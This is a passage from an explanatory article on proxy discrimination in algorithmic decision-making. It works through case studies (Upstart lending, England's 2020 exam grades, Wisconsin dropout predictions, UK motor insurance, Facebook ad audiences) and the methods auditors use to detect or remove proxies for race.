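Upstart also adjusted the incomes for colleges it classed as minority-serving, where at least 80% of students belonged to the same racial group. It compared each of these colleges with the average for minority-serving colleges, and every other college with the average for the rest. Suppose graduates earn an average of $40,000 in the minority-serving group and $50,000 in the other group. A minority-serving college whose graduates earn $44,000 is 10% above its group's average, so the model would treat it like a college in the other group whose graduates earn $55,000.

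This kind of adjustment can remove much of a gap, but the effect depends on where the cut-off falls. If the lender in Case 1 adjusted past default rates this way, only neighbourhood E, with a class share of 80%, would qualify. Its rate would fall from 18% to 11.75%, the average of the other four. Using the adjusted rates as predictions would then shrink the gap between members and non-members from 3.7 points to 0.7. If E's class share were 79%, the lender would adjust nothing and nearly the whole gap would remain.

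Relman Colfax looked for *close proxies*, features that predict the outcome solely or largely because they correlate with a protected characteristic. It found no quantitative evidence of any, but it tested features one at a time and could not rule out that combinations of them act as close proxies.

Relman Colfax found that Upstart's model approved Black applicants noticeably less often than White ones. The firm considered a gap large enough to investigate if one group's approval rate was below 90% of the other's. In an earlier report, the firm said it had measured the gap without adjusting for creditworthiness, so the gap alone doesn't establish discrimination. According to National Mortgage News' *Upstart says it's improving AI models after report finds race approval disparities*, Upstart called such gaps "an industry-wide challenge" and blamed decades of racial inequities, including in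 credit scores.

The monitor also identified an alternative model that would have narrowed the gap and would probably have been viable. Upstart updated its model before the analysis was finished, so the two sides moved on to discussing which alternatives it should adopt in future, and disagreed about how much accuracy an alternative could lose.

Suppose the current model scores 80.0 on a measure of accuracy, with a margin of error of one point, and a fairer alternative scores 79.6. Relman Colfax would accept the alternative because its score is within that margin. Upstart would directly compare the two models' predictions on the same loans. Much of the random error then cancels out, so the 0.4-point difference might have a margin of error of only 0.2, which would make the alternative measurably worse.

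Upstart's method is better at detecting whether accuracy has fallen at all. Relman Colfax, the monitor, objected that a real loss can still be too small to matter, and that lenders who insist on equal accuracy would rarely adopt a fairer model. The monitor's alternative model predicted default essentially as well as the original, although Upstart's model also has to predict early repayment. Upstart declined the recommendation, replying that its investors are highly sensitive to accuracy. It proposed its own method of reducing disparities, which Relman Colfax did not validate.

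The monitorship doesn't show whether graduates' incomes measured the college or the student. The approval gap is a result for the whole model, and the final report gives no separate result for those incomes.

### England's 2020 exam grades

When the British government cancelled the summer exams in 2020, England's exam regulator, Ofqual, used each school's past results to decide how many of its pupils could receive each grade. Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020) describes the method. For each subject, the model started with the school's recent results and adjusted them if the current pupils had done better or worse in earlier exams than their predecessors. It then assigned the resulting grades in the order in which teachers had ranked the pupils.

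Suppose a school enters 20 pupils for a subject and its past results imply two A grades. The two top-ranked pupils get them. If five pupils would have earned an A in the exam, three miss out, unless the group's earlier exam results had already raised the predicted number of A grades.

The method allowed for differences between pupils at the same school. If the teachers' ranking and the predicted number of each grade were both right, every pupil would get the right grade. But the predicted numbers depended heavily on other people's exams, so the method was most likely to give pupils the wrong grades in an unusually strong year.

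Ofqual had also asked teachers what grade each pupil would probably have achieved. Using those grades alone would have raised the share of A* grades at A level (the exams pupils take at 18) from 7.7% in 2019 to 13.9%. Ofqual considered this implausible and worried that some schools had been more optimistic than others. It tested 11 statistical approaches and chose this one because it was among the most accurate and the easiest for exam boards to apply.

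When Ofqual tested the method on 2019 results, more than 90% of predictions were within one grade of the actual result in 51 of 55 A-level subjects. In 2020, 96.4% of the calculated grades were within one grade of the teacher's grade. A one-grade error counts as a success in both figures, though a pupil can lose a university place over one grade.

The model also gave more weight to teachers' grades when a school had fewer than 15 pupils taking a subject, counting both current and past entries. Teachers' grades were usually more generous, so pupils in small classes were less likely to have their grades lowered.

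Ofqual expected a school's past results to account "indirectly" for the demographic make-up of its pupils. It wanted the process neither to widen nor to narrow existing gaps between groups, and when it analysed the calculated grades, it found no evidence that the process had introduced bias. An earlier check compared predicted and actual results for whole schools, which can miss errors that cancel out within a group, as with the town's default predictions.

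Critics objected to the use of school history before the results came out. One letter writer warned that pupils would be judged "on their schools' prior attainment and not on individual merit", feared that improving schools would lose out, and asked how the government would protect Black and poorer pupils. The letter appears in Schools Week's *John Dickens* (2021), a collection of correspondence released under freedom of information law.

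After the A-level results came out, pupils received the higher of the teacher's grade and the calculated grade, according to Ofqual's *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020). TeachingTimes' *An Evaluation of Centre Assessment Grades From Summer 2020* reports that two-thirds of A-level students had at least one result upgraded. It also reports Ofqual's finding that teachers' grades were about half a grade higher than results in previous years, but that most of the relationships between grades and school and pupil characteristics had barely changed. The switch therefore raised grades without removing the differences between schools.

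A school's past results reflect both the quality of its teaching and the strengths of the pupils it admits. Ofqual's model could predict grades without separating the two, since both would have affected exam results, and its accuracy doesn't show which mattered more.

### Wisconsin's dropout predictions

Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System, which the state ran from 2012 to 2023, estimated each younger pupil's chance of graduating from high school on time. It used more than 40 features, including the pupil's own test scores, attendance and race, as well as the average test scores of the pupil's year group and the share of that group who were not White. Race was therefore not a forbidden attribute, but the system is a good test of how much averages can predict without individual data.

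About 11% of pupils received a high-risk label each year. Just under 70% of them graduated on time, compared with nearly 97% of those labelled low-risk. Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023), in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, tested how much of this predictive power came from the individual data. Using about 160,000 pupils, they trained one model on all the features and another on school and district features only. They also added public district data, such as median income and spending per pupil. They then compared the 11% of pupils each model rated most at risk in a separate test set of about 40,000.

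| Pupils rated most at risk | All features | School and district only |
|---|---|---|
| Graduated on time | 61% | 68% |
| Male | 63% | 52.5% |
| Attendance rate | 88% | 91% |

In the first group, 39 of every 100 pupils failed to graduate on time, compared with 32 of every 100 in the second. Using the averages alone therefore identified about four-fifths as many such pupils.

Adding individual data to the averages raised the AUROC by 0.08, a substantial improvement in ranking pupils. It reduced squared error by only about 10%, which is partly why Perdomo and colleagues call the gain slight. Most of the predictive accuracy came from the averages.

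### What an individual score adds

The Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction describes the score as "calculated individually for each student". A score of 60 means that 60% of similar pupils in earlier years graduated on time. Yet Perdomo and colleagues found that their full model gave most pupils at the same school almost the same score. A counsellor can use such scores to see which schools have a problem, but they are little help in choosing between two pupils at one school.

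The researchers would therefore direct help to schools and districts. Five of Wisconsin's more than 500 high schools account for 10% of the state's dropouts. Perdomo told The Markup that using data from whole schools or districts would be equally reliable and "much more actionable". In The Markup's *Takeaways from Our Investigation into Wisconsin's Racially Inequitable Dropout Algorithm* (2023), Kennise Perry, a former Milwaukee pupil, objects that a high-risk label means "you're not even giving them a chance".

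The argument assumes that the same help would work equally well for either group of high-risk pupils. If it raised everyone's chance of graduating by five percentage points, helping 100 pupils from either group would produce five more graduates. The study doesn't test this assumption. Targeting schools would also miss struggling pupils elsewhere. The full model gave about 10% of the test pupils less than a 90% chance of graduating, but they fell outside the high-risk group when the model used only averages.

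Whether the original labels helped anyone is also uncertain. Perdomo and colleagues compared pupils just above and below the cut-off and estimated that a high-risk label raised the chance of graduating by about five percentage points, but the plausible range ran from a two-point fall to a 12-point rise.

The state also never systematically recorded how schools responded to the scores, according to a later paper, *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025).

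The labels also treated pupils of different races unequally. Among pupils whose real chance of graduating was 80%, White pupils had scores of around 0.35 and non-White pupils closer to 0.6. A school that helped the lowest scorers first would have reached White pupils before equally at-risk non-White ones.

The Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction withdrew the scores on 12 October 2023. In its letter to districts, the department said it wanted to explore tools that met schools' current needs, and didn't mention race or the research.

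Wisconsin's system comes closest to showing whether averages substituted for individual attributes. In Case 1, a model with only neighbourhood averages predicts that 15.6% of members will default, when 20% actually do, because it cannot tell which individuals are members. In Case 2, its predictions for members are correct on average. Perdomo and colleagues made a similar comparison and found that predictions from school and district data roughly matched the actual graduation rates of non-White pupils and of pupils from low-income families. For race and family income, Wisconsin therefore looks more like Case 2.

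The averages reveal a lot about each pupil's race and income. Segregation could produce the same result if they revealed both almost perfectly, but they don't. A model given only school and district data was wrong about whether a pupil was White 17% of the time, compared with 25% for always guessing the majority, so a large individual effect would probably have shown up in the check.

Even so, the result doesn't prove that the schools caused pupils to drop out. Families with similar difficulties may live in the same districts, and their children might have struggled at any school.

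### Car insurance by postcode in Britain

British motor insurers set prices partly by postcode. In March 2022 the charity Citizens Advice reported that people in areas where a high proportion of residents were people of colour paid at least £280 a year more for car insurance. Everyone in those postcodes paid the higher prices, whatever their ethnicity. The charity found that crime, deprivation, road accidents and population density could not account for the difference.

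Citizens Advice also examined 18,000 car insurance costs reported by people who came to it for debt advice. People of colour paid an average of £250 more, according to Claims Magazine's *People of colour face car insurance 'ethnicity penalty', finds Citizens Advice* (2022). A year later, the charity found the same average difference among more than 15,000 people, and a £300 difference for Black customers (Citizens Advice's *People of colour still paying £250 more on car insurance per year*).

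The Association of British Insurers replied that its members never use ethnicity to set prices. The association's director of general insurance policy said in Insurance Post's *Citizens Advice sounds alarm on car insurance ethnicity penalty* that two people of different ethnicities in the same postcode would pay the same if all other rating factors were equal. That is true of any price based on a group average, and it doesn't explain why prices differ between postcodes.

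The regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), published a much larger analysis in December 2025. In *Motor Insurance Pricing and Local Area Ethnicity in England and Wales*, Barakov, Barrett and colleagues studied 6.1 million policies and the ethnic make-up of areas with 1,000 to 3,000 residents. They adjusted premiums for insurers' expected claims costs, the driver's age, whether the area was urban or rural, and policy details. They estimated how much more drivers paid than they would in an otherwise similar area where everyone was White.

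| Place | Minority ethnic residents | Average premium | Unexplained difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ipswich | 6% | £356 | £4 |
| Bradford | 21% | £543 | £13 |
| Brixton | 35% | £635 | £22 |
| West London | 38% | £767 | £24 |
| Luton | 43% | £627 | £28 |

In Luton, the difference was almost £300 before the adjustment, so the adjustment accounted for about nine-tenths of it. Barakov and colleagues suggest the rest could come from operating costs, extra charges where insurers have little data, or risks missing from the forecasts. They could not check this because they did not have the insurers' full pricing algorithms.

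The main weakness of this analysis is that the expected claims costs come from the insurers' own models, which account for area. If those models overstated the risk in some areas, the adjustment would make the overcharging look justified. Barakov and colleagues found that actual claims broadly followed the forecasts, but 53% of the actual claims figures were missing or zero, so they could not use them to repeat the main analysis.

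Higher claims costs in an area could come from the place itself, since heavy traffic and car theft affect anyone who drives or parks there, or from the cars and driving records of its residents. Neither Citizens Advice nor the FCA could compare White and minority ethnic drivers with the same risk in the same area. Citizens Advice knew the ethnicity of its debt clients but didn't have their claims costs. The FCA had claims costs but knew only the ethnic make-up of each area.

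The dispute continued in July 2026, when Citizens Advice wrote to Parliament's Treasury Committee criticising the FCA for not intervening after its pricing research, according to Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from Citizens Advice on consumer finance follow-up, dated 6 July 2026* (2026).

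## How to tell whether a model uses a proxy

To find out whether a model uses a group average as a stand-in for race, an auditor needs to know people's race and their outcomes as well as the model. In the five-neighbourhood town, a lender that lacks residents' own membership gets the same formula in Case 1, where only a person's own membership affects default, and in Case 2, where only the neighbourhood does. The main tests give these answers about the class share in that formula:

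| Test | Case 1 | Case 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Does it predict membership? | Yes | Yes |
| Does it predict membership and also move the output? | Yes | Yes |
| Would changing it change the decision? | Yes | Yes |
| Does its coefficient shrink when the model also has membership? | Yes, from 0.10 to 0 | No |

The first three tests cannot separate the cases because they don't compare the default rates of members and non-members in the same neighbourhood.

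### What counts as a proxy

The right test depends on how "proxy" is defined. Tschantz breaks existing definitions into seven conditions, and the more of them hold, the better the word fits. Besides capacity and use, a definition may require that the model leaves out the attribute itself, or that its decisions differ between the classes. It may also require that using the feature causes that difference, that the model uses the feature because of its link to the attribute, or that it does so because the attribute is missing.

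One objection to the weaker conditions is that almost every feature meets them. Tschantz concedes that an auditor could go "proxy fishing", because most features correlate with race in some population and some training methods give every feature a little weight. Tschantz suggests starting with the features that have the most capacity or meet the most conditions. An auditor can use this to decide which features to examine first, but not to establish when a lender has done something wrong.

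Hellman (2025) argues in *Why The Proxy Problem Is So Hard* that measurement alone cannot establish whether a model uses a proxy. In her view, calling a feature a proxy for race means saying that people should treat its use like the use of race. Whether they should depends on what discrimination is and why the law protects race, and both questions are contested.

Hellman tests the main definitions on examples. The legal scholars Anya Prince and Daniel Schwarcz call a feature a proxy if it predicts the outcome only because it correlates with the forbidden attribute. This definition covers a life insurer that is barred from using genetic information but uses membership of a Facebook support group for people with a genetic disease. It doesn't cover a lender that unintentionally excludes Black and Latino borrowers by using zip codes, because zip codes also reflect wealth and would still predict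 repayment after controlling for race.

Other definitions require a history of discrimination that explains the link. They cover the zip codes but probably not the Facebook group. The philosopher Gabbrielle Johnson defends a version that doesn't require the feature to correlate with race today. A third approach, found in American constitutional law, requires intent.

In the town, the class share is a proxy under Prince and Schwarcz's definition only in Case 1. If past redlining created the segregation, the class share is a proxy under the historical definition in both cases.

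One reply to Hellman is that auditors can measure what a model does and leave the moral judgement to others. Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues (2017) divide the work this way in *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems*, where an algorithm finds each use of a proxy and people decide whether it is acceptable. The reply only partly succeeds, because someone must still choose what to measure, and in Case 2 that choice determines whether there is anything to judge.

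### Predicting the attribute from a feature

The least strict test measures capacity, usually with an average such as the AUROC. An average can miss a feature that gives away the membership of only a few people. Sharma (2026), in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, therefore looks only at a feature's most revealing region. The auditor divides the feature's values into regions, for example ten of equal size, and finds the share of class members in each. The test flags the feature if the highest share reaches the threshold

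T = Bπ / (1 − π + Bπ)

Here π is the class's share of the whole population. The auditor chooses B, which is how many times a region must multiply the odds of membership. In the town, the odds are 0.30 to 0.70 overall and 0.80 to 0.20 in neighbourhood E, so

B = (0.80 / 0.20) / (0.30 / 0.70) ≈ 9.3

Sharma illustrates the test with B values of 3 and 19. In the town these give thresholds of 56% and 89%, so neighbourhood would fail the test when B is 3 and pass when B is 19. Fixing B instead of T applies the same standard to large and small classes. To reach a fixed threshold of 95%, a region would have to multiply the odds by 614 for a class that makes up 3% of the population, but by only 4.75 for one that makes up 80%.

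In one simulation, Sharma concentrated members of a class in a small part of a feature's range. The class made up 78% of the region where it was most common, compared with 20% overall, but the AUROC was 0.52, barely better than guessing.

The result depends on the size of the regions. Merging D and E would lower the highest share in the town to 60% and reduce B to 3.5. If each region contained one person, the highest share would always be 100%. Small regions also produce high shares by chance, so Sharma recommends comparing the threshold with the lower end of a confidence interval.

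A more serious problem arises when nobody has recorded race and the auditor estimates it with BISG, which uses surnames and addresses. Sharma lowers the threshold to allow for errors in the estimates, assuming that the errors are unrelated to the feature under test. Sharma notes that this assumption fails for ZIP codes, because BISG already uses location. The same objection applies to any neighbourhood average.

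Sharma leaves the outcome out of the test so that a feature's status does not change between prediction tasks. The class share therefore scores 9.3 in both Case 1 and Case 2.

### Adjusting a feature that fails

Lenders usually delete a feature that they judge to be a proxy. Sharma offers a *feature adjuster* as an alternative. It corrects each person's value for that feature, using their other features to calculate the correction. The adjuster is trained to lower the highest regional share without changing the values too much. It needs people's race only during training.

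On synthetic data, the adjuster lowered the highest share by 35 to 72%, and every feature that had failed the test then passed. When a feature strongly predicted the outcome, adjusting it preserved 68 to 90% of the accuracy that deleting it would have lost.

Sharma also tried it on a model that predicts whether Californians earn more than $50,000. Among people without a high-school diploma, at least 29% belonged to the census category "some other race", compared with 12% of the whole sample. Removing education from the model lowered the AUROC from 0.896 to 0.887. One type of adjuster kept 51% to 89% of that difference, depending on how heavily it altered the values.

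The adjusted feature reveals less about race on its own, but the full set of features reveals exactly as much as before. The correction depends only on features that the model also receives, so a flexible enough model could compute the correction, subtract it and recover the original value. Sharma acknowledges that features can pass the test one at a time and still reveal the class together.

Sharma works for Upstart, the lending platform whose use of college averages led to outside monitoring. Upstart funded the research and has applied for patents on the methods.

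### Searching inside the model

Datta and colleagues count a feature as a proxy only if it both predicts the forbidden attribute and influences the model's output. They search a model's code for any intermediate calculation that does both.

One example is a bank that serves two mostly White zip codes and two mostly Black ones. If it lends only in one mostly White zip code and one mostly Black one, zip code affects its decisions and could reveal race. But the rule "lives in one of these two zip codes" is unrelated to race, so the search for proxies finds nothing wrong.

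A bank could also hide its use of race. Suppose it lends to people in the White zip codes who are keen to borrow and to people in the Black zip codes who are not keen. If half the people in each set of zip codes are keen, approval rates are equal and an outside auditor sees no gap. The search would still find the step that sorts applicants by race.

The calculation and the class must each predict the other. Tschantz gives the example of a gym with separate locker rooms for men and women. The choice of locker room is a proxy for sex, but the individual locker is not, because nobody could predict a locker number from a person's sex. Without the two-way condition, almost any detailed set of features would count as a proxy.

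In the town, a decision tree might first split applicants by whether they live in E. This split matches membership for 82% of residents and moves the predicted risk from 11.75% to 18%, so the search would flag it unless the auditor required a closer match.

The method requires access to the model's code. Datta and colleagues prove that no definition based only on a model's inputs and outputs can satisfy a set of basic requirements for proxy use. The drawback is that two models which always make the same decisions can get different verdicts if their programmers wrote them differently.

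The search also can't show why the calculation is useful. Tschantz imagines a model that predicts which exit a gym member will use. The model would use the member's locker room because of where the room is, but the search would still flag the locker room as a proxy for sex.

### Changing the proxy

Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017), in *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, ask what would happen to the model's decisions if somebody changed the proxy. A model with output *R* shows no proxy discrimination based on *P* if, for any two values *p* and *p*′,

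P(*R* | do(*P* = *p*)) = P(*R* | do(*P* = *p*′))

The term do(*P* = *p*) means setting the proxy to *p* for everyone, rather than selecting the people who already have that value. In both cases of the town example, moving everyone from A to E would raise their predicted risk from 10.5% to 18%, so the model fails.

This test includes indirect effects. Suppose that raising the class share in a person's neighbourhood from 0 to 100% makes them miss two more payments, and that a model without the class share adds three points of risk for each missed payment. Moving someone from A to E would then cause 1.5 more missed payments and add 4.5 points, even though the lender had deleted the neighbourhood data.

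To cancel this effect, the lender would have to put the class share back with a coefficient of −0.06. In general, if the proxy changes another feature by β and the model gives that feature a weight of λ, the proxy needs a weight of −λβ. Deleting the proxy is enough only if it doesn't affect the other features.

The test permits race to affect missed payments in other ways. It also requires the auditor to assume a diagram of what causes what. Kilbertus and colleagues prove that an auditor cannot, in general, tell from data on attributes, features and outcomes whether an attribute affects a decision by an unacceptable route, because different causes can produce identical data.

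Tschantz objects to their requirement that the attribute affect the proxy. An employer wanting to avoid staff with high healthcare costs could ask applicants whether they would collect shopping carts. Willingness to do so would work as a proxy for low costs even though it doesn't result from them, since good health explains both.

### Adding the attribute back

The *add-back test* applies Prince and Schwarcz's definition. The auditor retrains the model with the forbidden attribute included and checks whether the coefficient on the suspected proxy changes. In Case 1 the coefficient on the class share falls from 0.10 to 0, and in Case 2 it stays at 0.10.

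Most real cases probably lie in between. If the coefficient fell from 0.10 to 0.06, 40% of the original coefficient would have come from standing in for membership. The remaining 0.06 could come from the place itself or from how people sort between places.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ran an early large version of this test after Congress asked it to study credit-based insurance scores, which insurers calculate from credit reports to predict claims. *Credit-Based Insurance Scores* (FTC, 2007) reports that, among car insurance customers, the median Black customer's score was at the 23rd percentile of all scores, the median Hispanic customer's at the 32nd and the median White customer's at the 54th.

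The FTC first found that scores predicted claims within each racial group, so the scores could not be only a proxy for race. It then compared models with and without controls for race, ethnicity and neighbourhood income. The table gives the predicted risk of customers in the lowest tenth of scores as a multiple of the risk in the highest tenth.

| Type of cover | Without the controls | With the controls |
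|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive | 1.95 | 1.74 |
| Bodily injury | 2.20 | 2.10 |
| Collision | 2.03 | 1.93 |

For the fourth type, damage to other people's property, the FTC found no proxy effect. Across all types of cover, using scores raised the average predicted risk of Black customers by 10% without the controls and 8.9% with them. For Hispanic customers, the figures were 4.2% and 3.5%. By this measure, the proxy effect accounted for about a tenth of the scores' effect on Black customers and a sixth of their effect on Hispanic customers.

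The FTC ran the same test on claims risk in the customer's area, a measure closer to a group average. This measure raised Hispanic customers' predicted risk by 3.3% without the controls and 2.2% with them, so the controls removed a third of its effect. For Black customers, the increase fell from 5.4% to 4.7%.

The large drop for comprehensive cover is harder to interpret because this cover includes theft, and the FTC had no good measure of how theft risk varied by area. The controls for race may therefore have acted as a proxy for where people lived, which is the reverse of the usual concern.

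The FTC also built a scoring model that controlled for race during training. It used 13 of the 15 credit variables in a model built without the controls, predicted claims about as well, and left the gaps between racial groups almost unchanged. This shows that a disparity can be large even when the proxy effect is small.

Critics disputed the FTC's data and emphasis. A lawyer at the National Consumer Law Center said in a Consumer Federation of America (2007) statement that the FTC "downplays its own findings about the racial impact". The trade publication insideARM reported that the data came from five insurers with 27% of the market, and that one of the five commissioners dissented because she distrusted the data.

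Regulators and others have since adopted parts of this approach. Sharma cites a 2012 Federal Reserve definition under which a feature is a proxy only if it predicts the outcome through its association with the protected class. The monitor of Upstart's model used similar reasoning to look for close proxies. Insurance regulators have moved towards testing for unequal results, often without records of customers' race. According to *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, Colorado's draft testing rules and New York's guidance both allow for estimates of race.

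### Measuring gaps when nobody has recorded race

An audit that uses estimated race usually measures the gap between groups without testing whether a proxy caused it. Even so, a regulator's BISG estimates of race supported a $98 million fine against a large car lender (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018, *Fairness Under Unawareness*).

Many auditors assign each person a race if its estimated probability passes a cut-off, such as 50%. Chen and colleagues show how this can exaggerate a gap between races. Suppose a lender approves everyone in a rich neighbourhood that is 70% White and nobody in an equally large poor one that is 30% White. The true approval rates are 70% for White applicants and 30% for non-White applicants. The cut-off labels everyone in the first neighbourhood White and everyone in the second non-White, so the 40-point gap appears to be 100 points.

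Their alternative is *weighting*. With only addresses to go on, it amounts to the neighbourhood model, so each resident of E counts as 0.8 of a member and 0.2 of a non-member. Applied to the town, the two methods give these gaps between members and non-members, in percentage points:

| What the auditor measures | True gap | 50% cut-off | Weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals, if the lender refuses only E | 47.6 | 100 | 47.6 |
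| Defaults in Case 1 | 10 | 6.25 | 3.7 |
| Defaults in Case 2 | 3.7 | 6.25 | 3.7 |

The cut-off is wrong every time, and not always in the same direction. Weighting is right when members and non-members with the same address have the same average outcome, as they do in the first and third rows. Its error in the gap is

−(average covariance of membership and outcome among people with the same address) / [*p*(1 − *p*)]

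In Case 1 this is −0.0133 / 0.21, or −6.3 points. Weighting therefore understates a gap when members also fare worse than their neighbours.

Chen and colleagues tested both methods on about 17 million American mortgage applications that recorded the applicant's race, estimating race from census tract alone. Cut-offs overstated the gaps in approval between White applicants and Black or Hispanic ones, while weighting understated them. Raising the cut-off from 50% to 90% increased the overstatement and raised the share of applicants without a label from 6.5% to 63%. The researchers warn against concluding that lower cut-offs are safer, because the error was smaller at 50% only because two biases partly cancelled each other out.

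*Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (McCartan, Fisher and colleagues, 2023) uses surnames to correct the error. It assumes that surname is unrelated to the outcome among people of the same race who live in the same place and share the same other recorded characteristics. Suppose that in E, 90% of people with one surname are members, compared with 60% of people with another. In Case 1, their default rates would be 19% and 16%. Since a 30-point difference in membership produces a 3-point difference in default, the gap between members and non-members in E must be 10 points. In Case 2, both rates would be 18%, which implies no gap between members and non-members in E. Surnames can therefore distinguish two cases that neighbourhood averages cannot.

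The researchers tested the method on North Carolina voters, who report their race. The true gap between Black and White voters in the rate of registering as Democrats was 54.6 percentage points. Weighting gave an estimate of 24.1 points, and the new method gave 48.5.

The assumption fails if decision-makers discriminate by name. It can also fail when a racial category is too broad. "Asian", for example, includes people of Indian and Vietnamese descent, who have different surnames and different average incomes. *ℓBISG* (2026) derives the bias that results from assigning race by surname when the assumption fails.

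Other researchers still use the probabilities, but in different ways. *Observing Context Improves Disparity Estimation when Race is Unobserved* (2024) improves the predictions of race before estimating a gap. *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race* (2025) replaces weighting with an estimator designed to approach the true gap in loan approvals as the amount of data increases.

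An auditor who can learn the race of even a small sample may be safer reporting a range than a single figure. *Estimating and Implementing Conventional Fairness Metrics With Probabilistic Protected Features*, by Elzayn, Black and colleagues, pairs weighting with a regression of the outcome on the estimated probability. In the town, these two methods amount to the neighbourhood model and Goodman's regression, so the range is again 3.7 to 10 points.

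The auditor can use the sample to check whether the two patterns have the same direction. They would have opposite directions if members defaulted less often than their neighbours but lived in riskier places, and the true gap could then fall outside the range. On voter and criminal justice data, the ranges were up to 5.5 times narrower than those from earlier methods.

The add-back test can also fail when race is estimated. Suppose an auditor in Case 1 labels everyone in E a member and adds that label to the lender's model. The five default rates still lie on the line 10% + 0.10 × class share, so the class share keeps its coefficient of 0.10 and the label gets a coefficient of zero. The result looks just like Case 2, so the auditor would clear a feature that works only as a proxy.

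## What happens when proxy features are removed or adjusted

Deleting a proxy feature narrows the gap between classes only if the remaining features cannot replace it. A lender can close the gap by deleting enough features, but it loses their information about real differences in risk. More precisely, it can train the model with the forbidden attribute and then average the attribute out of the predictions. In the five-neighbourhood town, this method removes the whole gap in Case 1, where only a person's own membership affects default, and keeps the real differences in Case 2, where only the neighbourhood affects default.

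### Deleting one average

In Case 1 the surviving gap is β × η² × *R*². Deleting an average changes only *R*², the fraction of the variation in class share that the model's averages explain. The earlier lender's model uses median income and school test scores, and a gap of 3.3 points remains. Suppose both averages have a correlation of −0.8 with the class share and 0.42 with each other.

If the lender deletes the test scores, the gap falls only to 2.3 points. Training partly offsets the deletion by giving neighbourhood income more weight. Living in a neighbourhood one standard deviation poorer adds 1.6 points to a person's predicted risk before the deletion and 2.2 points after. If the two averages had a correlation of 0.9, deleting one would lower the gap only from 2.5 points to 2.3.

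Deleting every neighbourhood average closes the gap, but in Case 2 this is a mistake because everyone then gets a prediction of 13%, even though residents of E have a higher risk than residents of A.

### Where deletion works

Deletion works best when segregation is low or the data contain few substitutes. Ceccon and colleagues tested the second condition by corrupting training data. They relabelled some or all of a disadvantaged group's good outcomes as bad and trained models without the protected attribute. They then measured, on uncorrupted test data, how much less often the models recognised good outcomes in that group than in the advantaged group.

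In income data, where the other features predicted sex with an AUROC of 0.93, corrupting all the good outcomes widened this gap from 8 to 55 percentage points. In employment data, where the other features predicted ethnicity with an AUROC of only 0.68, the gap went from 5 to 9 points, a change indistinguishable from chance. Leaving out the attribute therefore worked fairly well as a defence in the employment data but poorly in the income data. Deleting the strongest proxies one at a time reduced the damage from corrupted outcomes in both data sets, more so in the income data.

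Höltgen and Oliver (2025), in *Reconsidering Fairness Through Unawareness From the Perspective of Model Multiplicity*, also defend unawareness, which means leaving the protected attribute out of the model. Across several data sets and types of model, they found that this could reduce disparities in decisions with almost no loss of accuracy. They report the same result for a European programme that assigned unemployed people to job training.

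Suppose a lender in the town refuses anyone with a predicted risk above 15% in Case 1. If its model includes membership, it refuses all the members and nobody else, so the gap in refusal rates between members and non-members is 100 percentage points. The gap falls to 47.6 points if the model has only the class share, because the lender then refuses the residents of E. The second model's average squared error is only about 1% higher, since most of the error comes from chance differences in who defaults.

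Höltgen and Oliver add that logistic regression, a common model for yes-or-no outcomes, can make disparities worse when it includes the attribute. The model applies the same log-odds penalty to every member of a group, which changes probabilities most near 50%, where many decisions have their cut-off. A penalty of 0.5 lowers a 95% chance of success to 92% and a 55% chance to 43%.

### Where deletion backfires

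Deleting a proxy can also increase disparities. *Repairing without Retraining* (2019) simulated an outcome that was likely when two features had the same value. The features matched for 75% of one class and 80% of the other, but each feature alone differed much more between the classes. Deleting one of them raised the study's measure of discrimination from 14.0% to 24.8%, because the model could no longer compare the two and relied on the one that remained.

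Leaving out the attribute itself can harm the protected class when its members are safer than their neighbours. In the earlier variant of the town where members default 10 percentage points less often than their neighbours but tend to live in riskier places, their average risk is 11.1%. A model with only the class share predicts 15.6% for them, because it gives them the same prediction as their neighbours.

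*On the Fairness of Machine-Assisted Human Decisions* (2021) argues on theoretical grounds that when a person with biased beliefs makes decisions with a model's help, excluding close proxies can widen disparities because the predictions become less informative about true differences between groups. For example, a loan officer who overestimates a group's risk might correct that belief after seeing accurate scores, but not after seeing a score of 13% for everyone.

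### Facebook's special audiences

Facebook's Lookalike Audiences tool takes an advertiser's list of people and finds other users who resemble them. Under a March 2019 settlement of a lawsuit by the National Fair Housing Alliance and others, Facebook built a version for housing, credit and job advertisements, called Special Ad Audiences. The new version ignored age, gender, relationship status, religious and political views, school, ZIP code and whom a user was interested in. It could still consider region, profession and field of study, and it matched people by their online behaviour.

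Sapiezynski, Ghosh and colleagues (2019) compared the two tools in *Algorithms that "Don't See Color"*. They used American voter records to build lists of 10,000 people with a known mix of genders, ages or races, and gave each list to both tools. To measure the gender and age of the two resulting audiences, they ran the same advertisement to both and recorded who received it.

With a list of women only, women made up 96.1% of the people reached through the original tool and 91.2% of those reached through the new one. With a list of men only, men made up more than 95% of the people reached through either tool. With a list of people aged 18 to 24, the people reached had an average age of 21.9 with either tool.

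Facebook doesn't report who receives advertisements by race, so the researchers estimated how many North Carolina voters of known race were in each audience.

| Source list | Tool | Black voters included | White voters included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black voters | Original | 61.0% | 16.0% |
| Black voters | Special | 62.3% | 12.3% |
| White voters | Original | 16.9% | 42.0% |
| White voters | Special | 10.4% | 35.8% |

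In this comparison the racial skew was slightly larger with the new tool. When the researchers repeated the test with 20 lists for each race, the skew was slightly smaller with the new tool. They did not know the race of most people in the audiences, so they call the racial results suggestive.

These lists were a severe test because the researchers chose people by gender, age or race, and the tool is designed to find what the people on a list have in common. They also ran a more realistic test with a list of Facebook employees. For a job advertisement, the new tool used this list to produce an audience that was 88% male, compared with 54% for a list of random users.

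Sapiezynski and colleagues attribute the result to the many remaining inputs that correlate with the deleted ones, and they don't accuse Facebook of breaking the settlement. The experiment can't show which remaining inputs were responsible, or how much effect deleting school and ZIP code had.

### Amsterdam's welfare model

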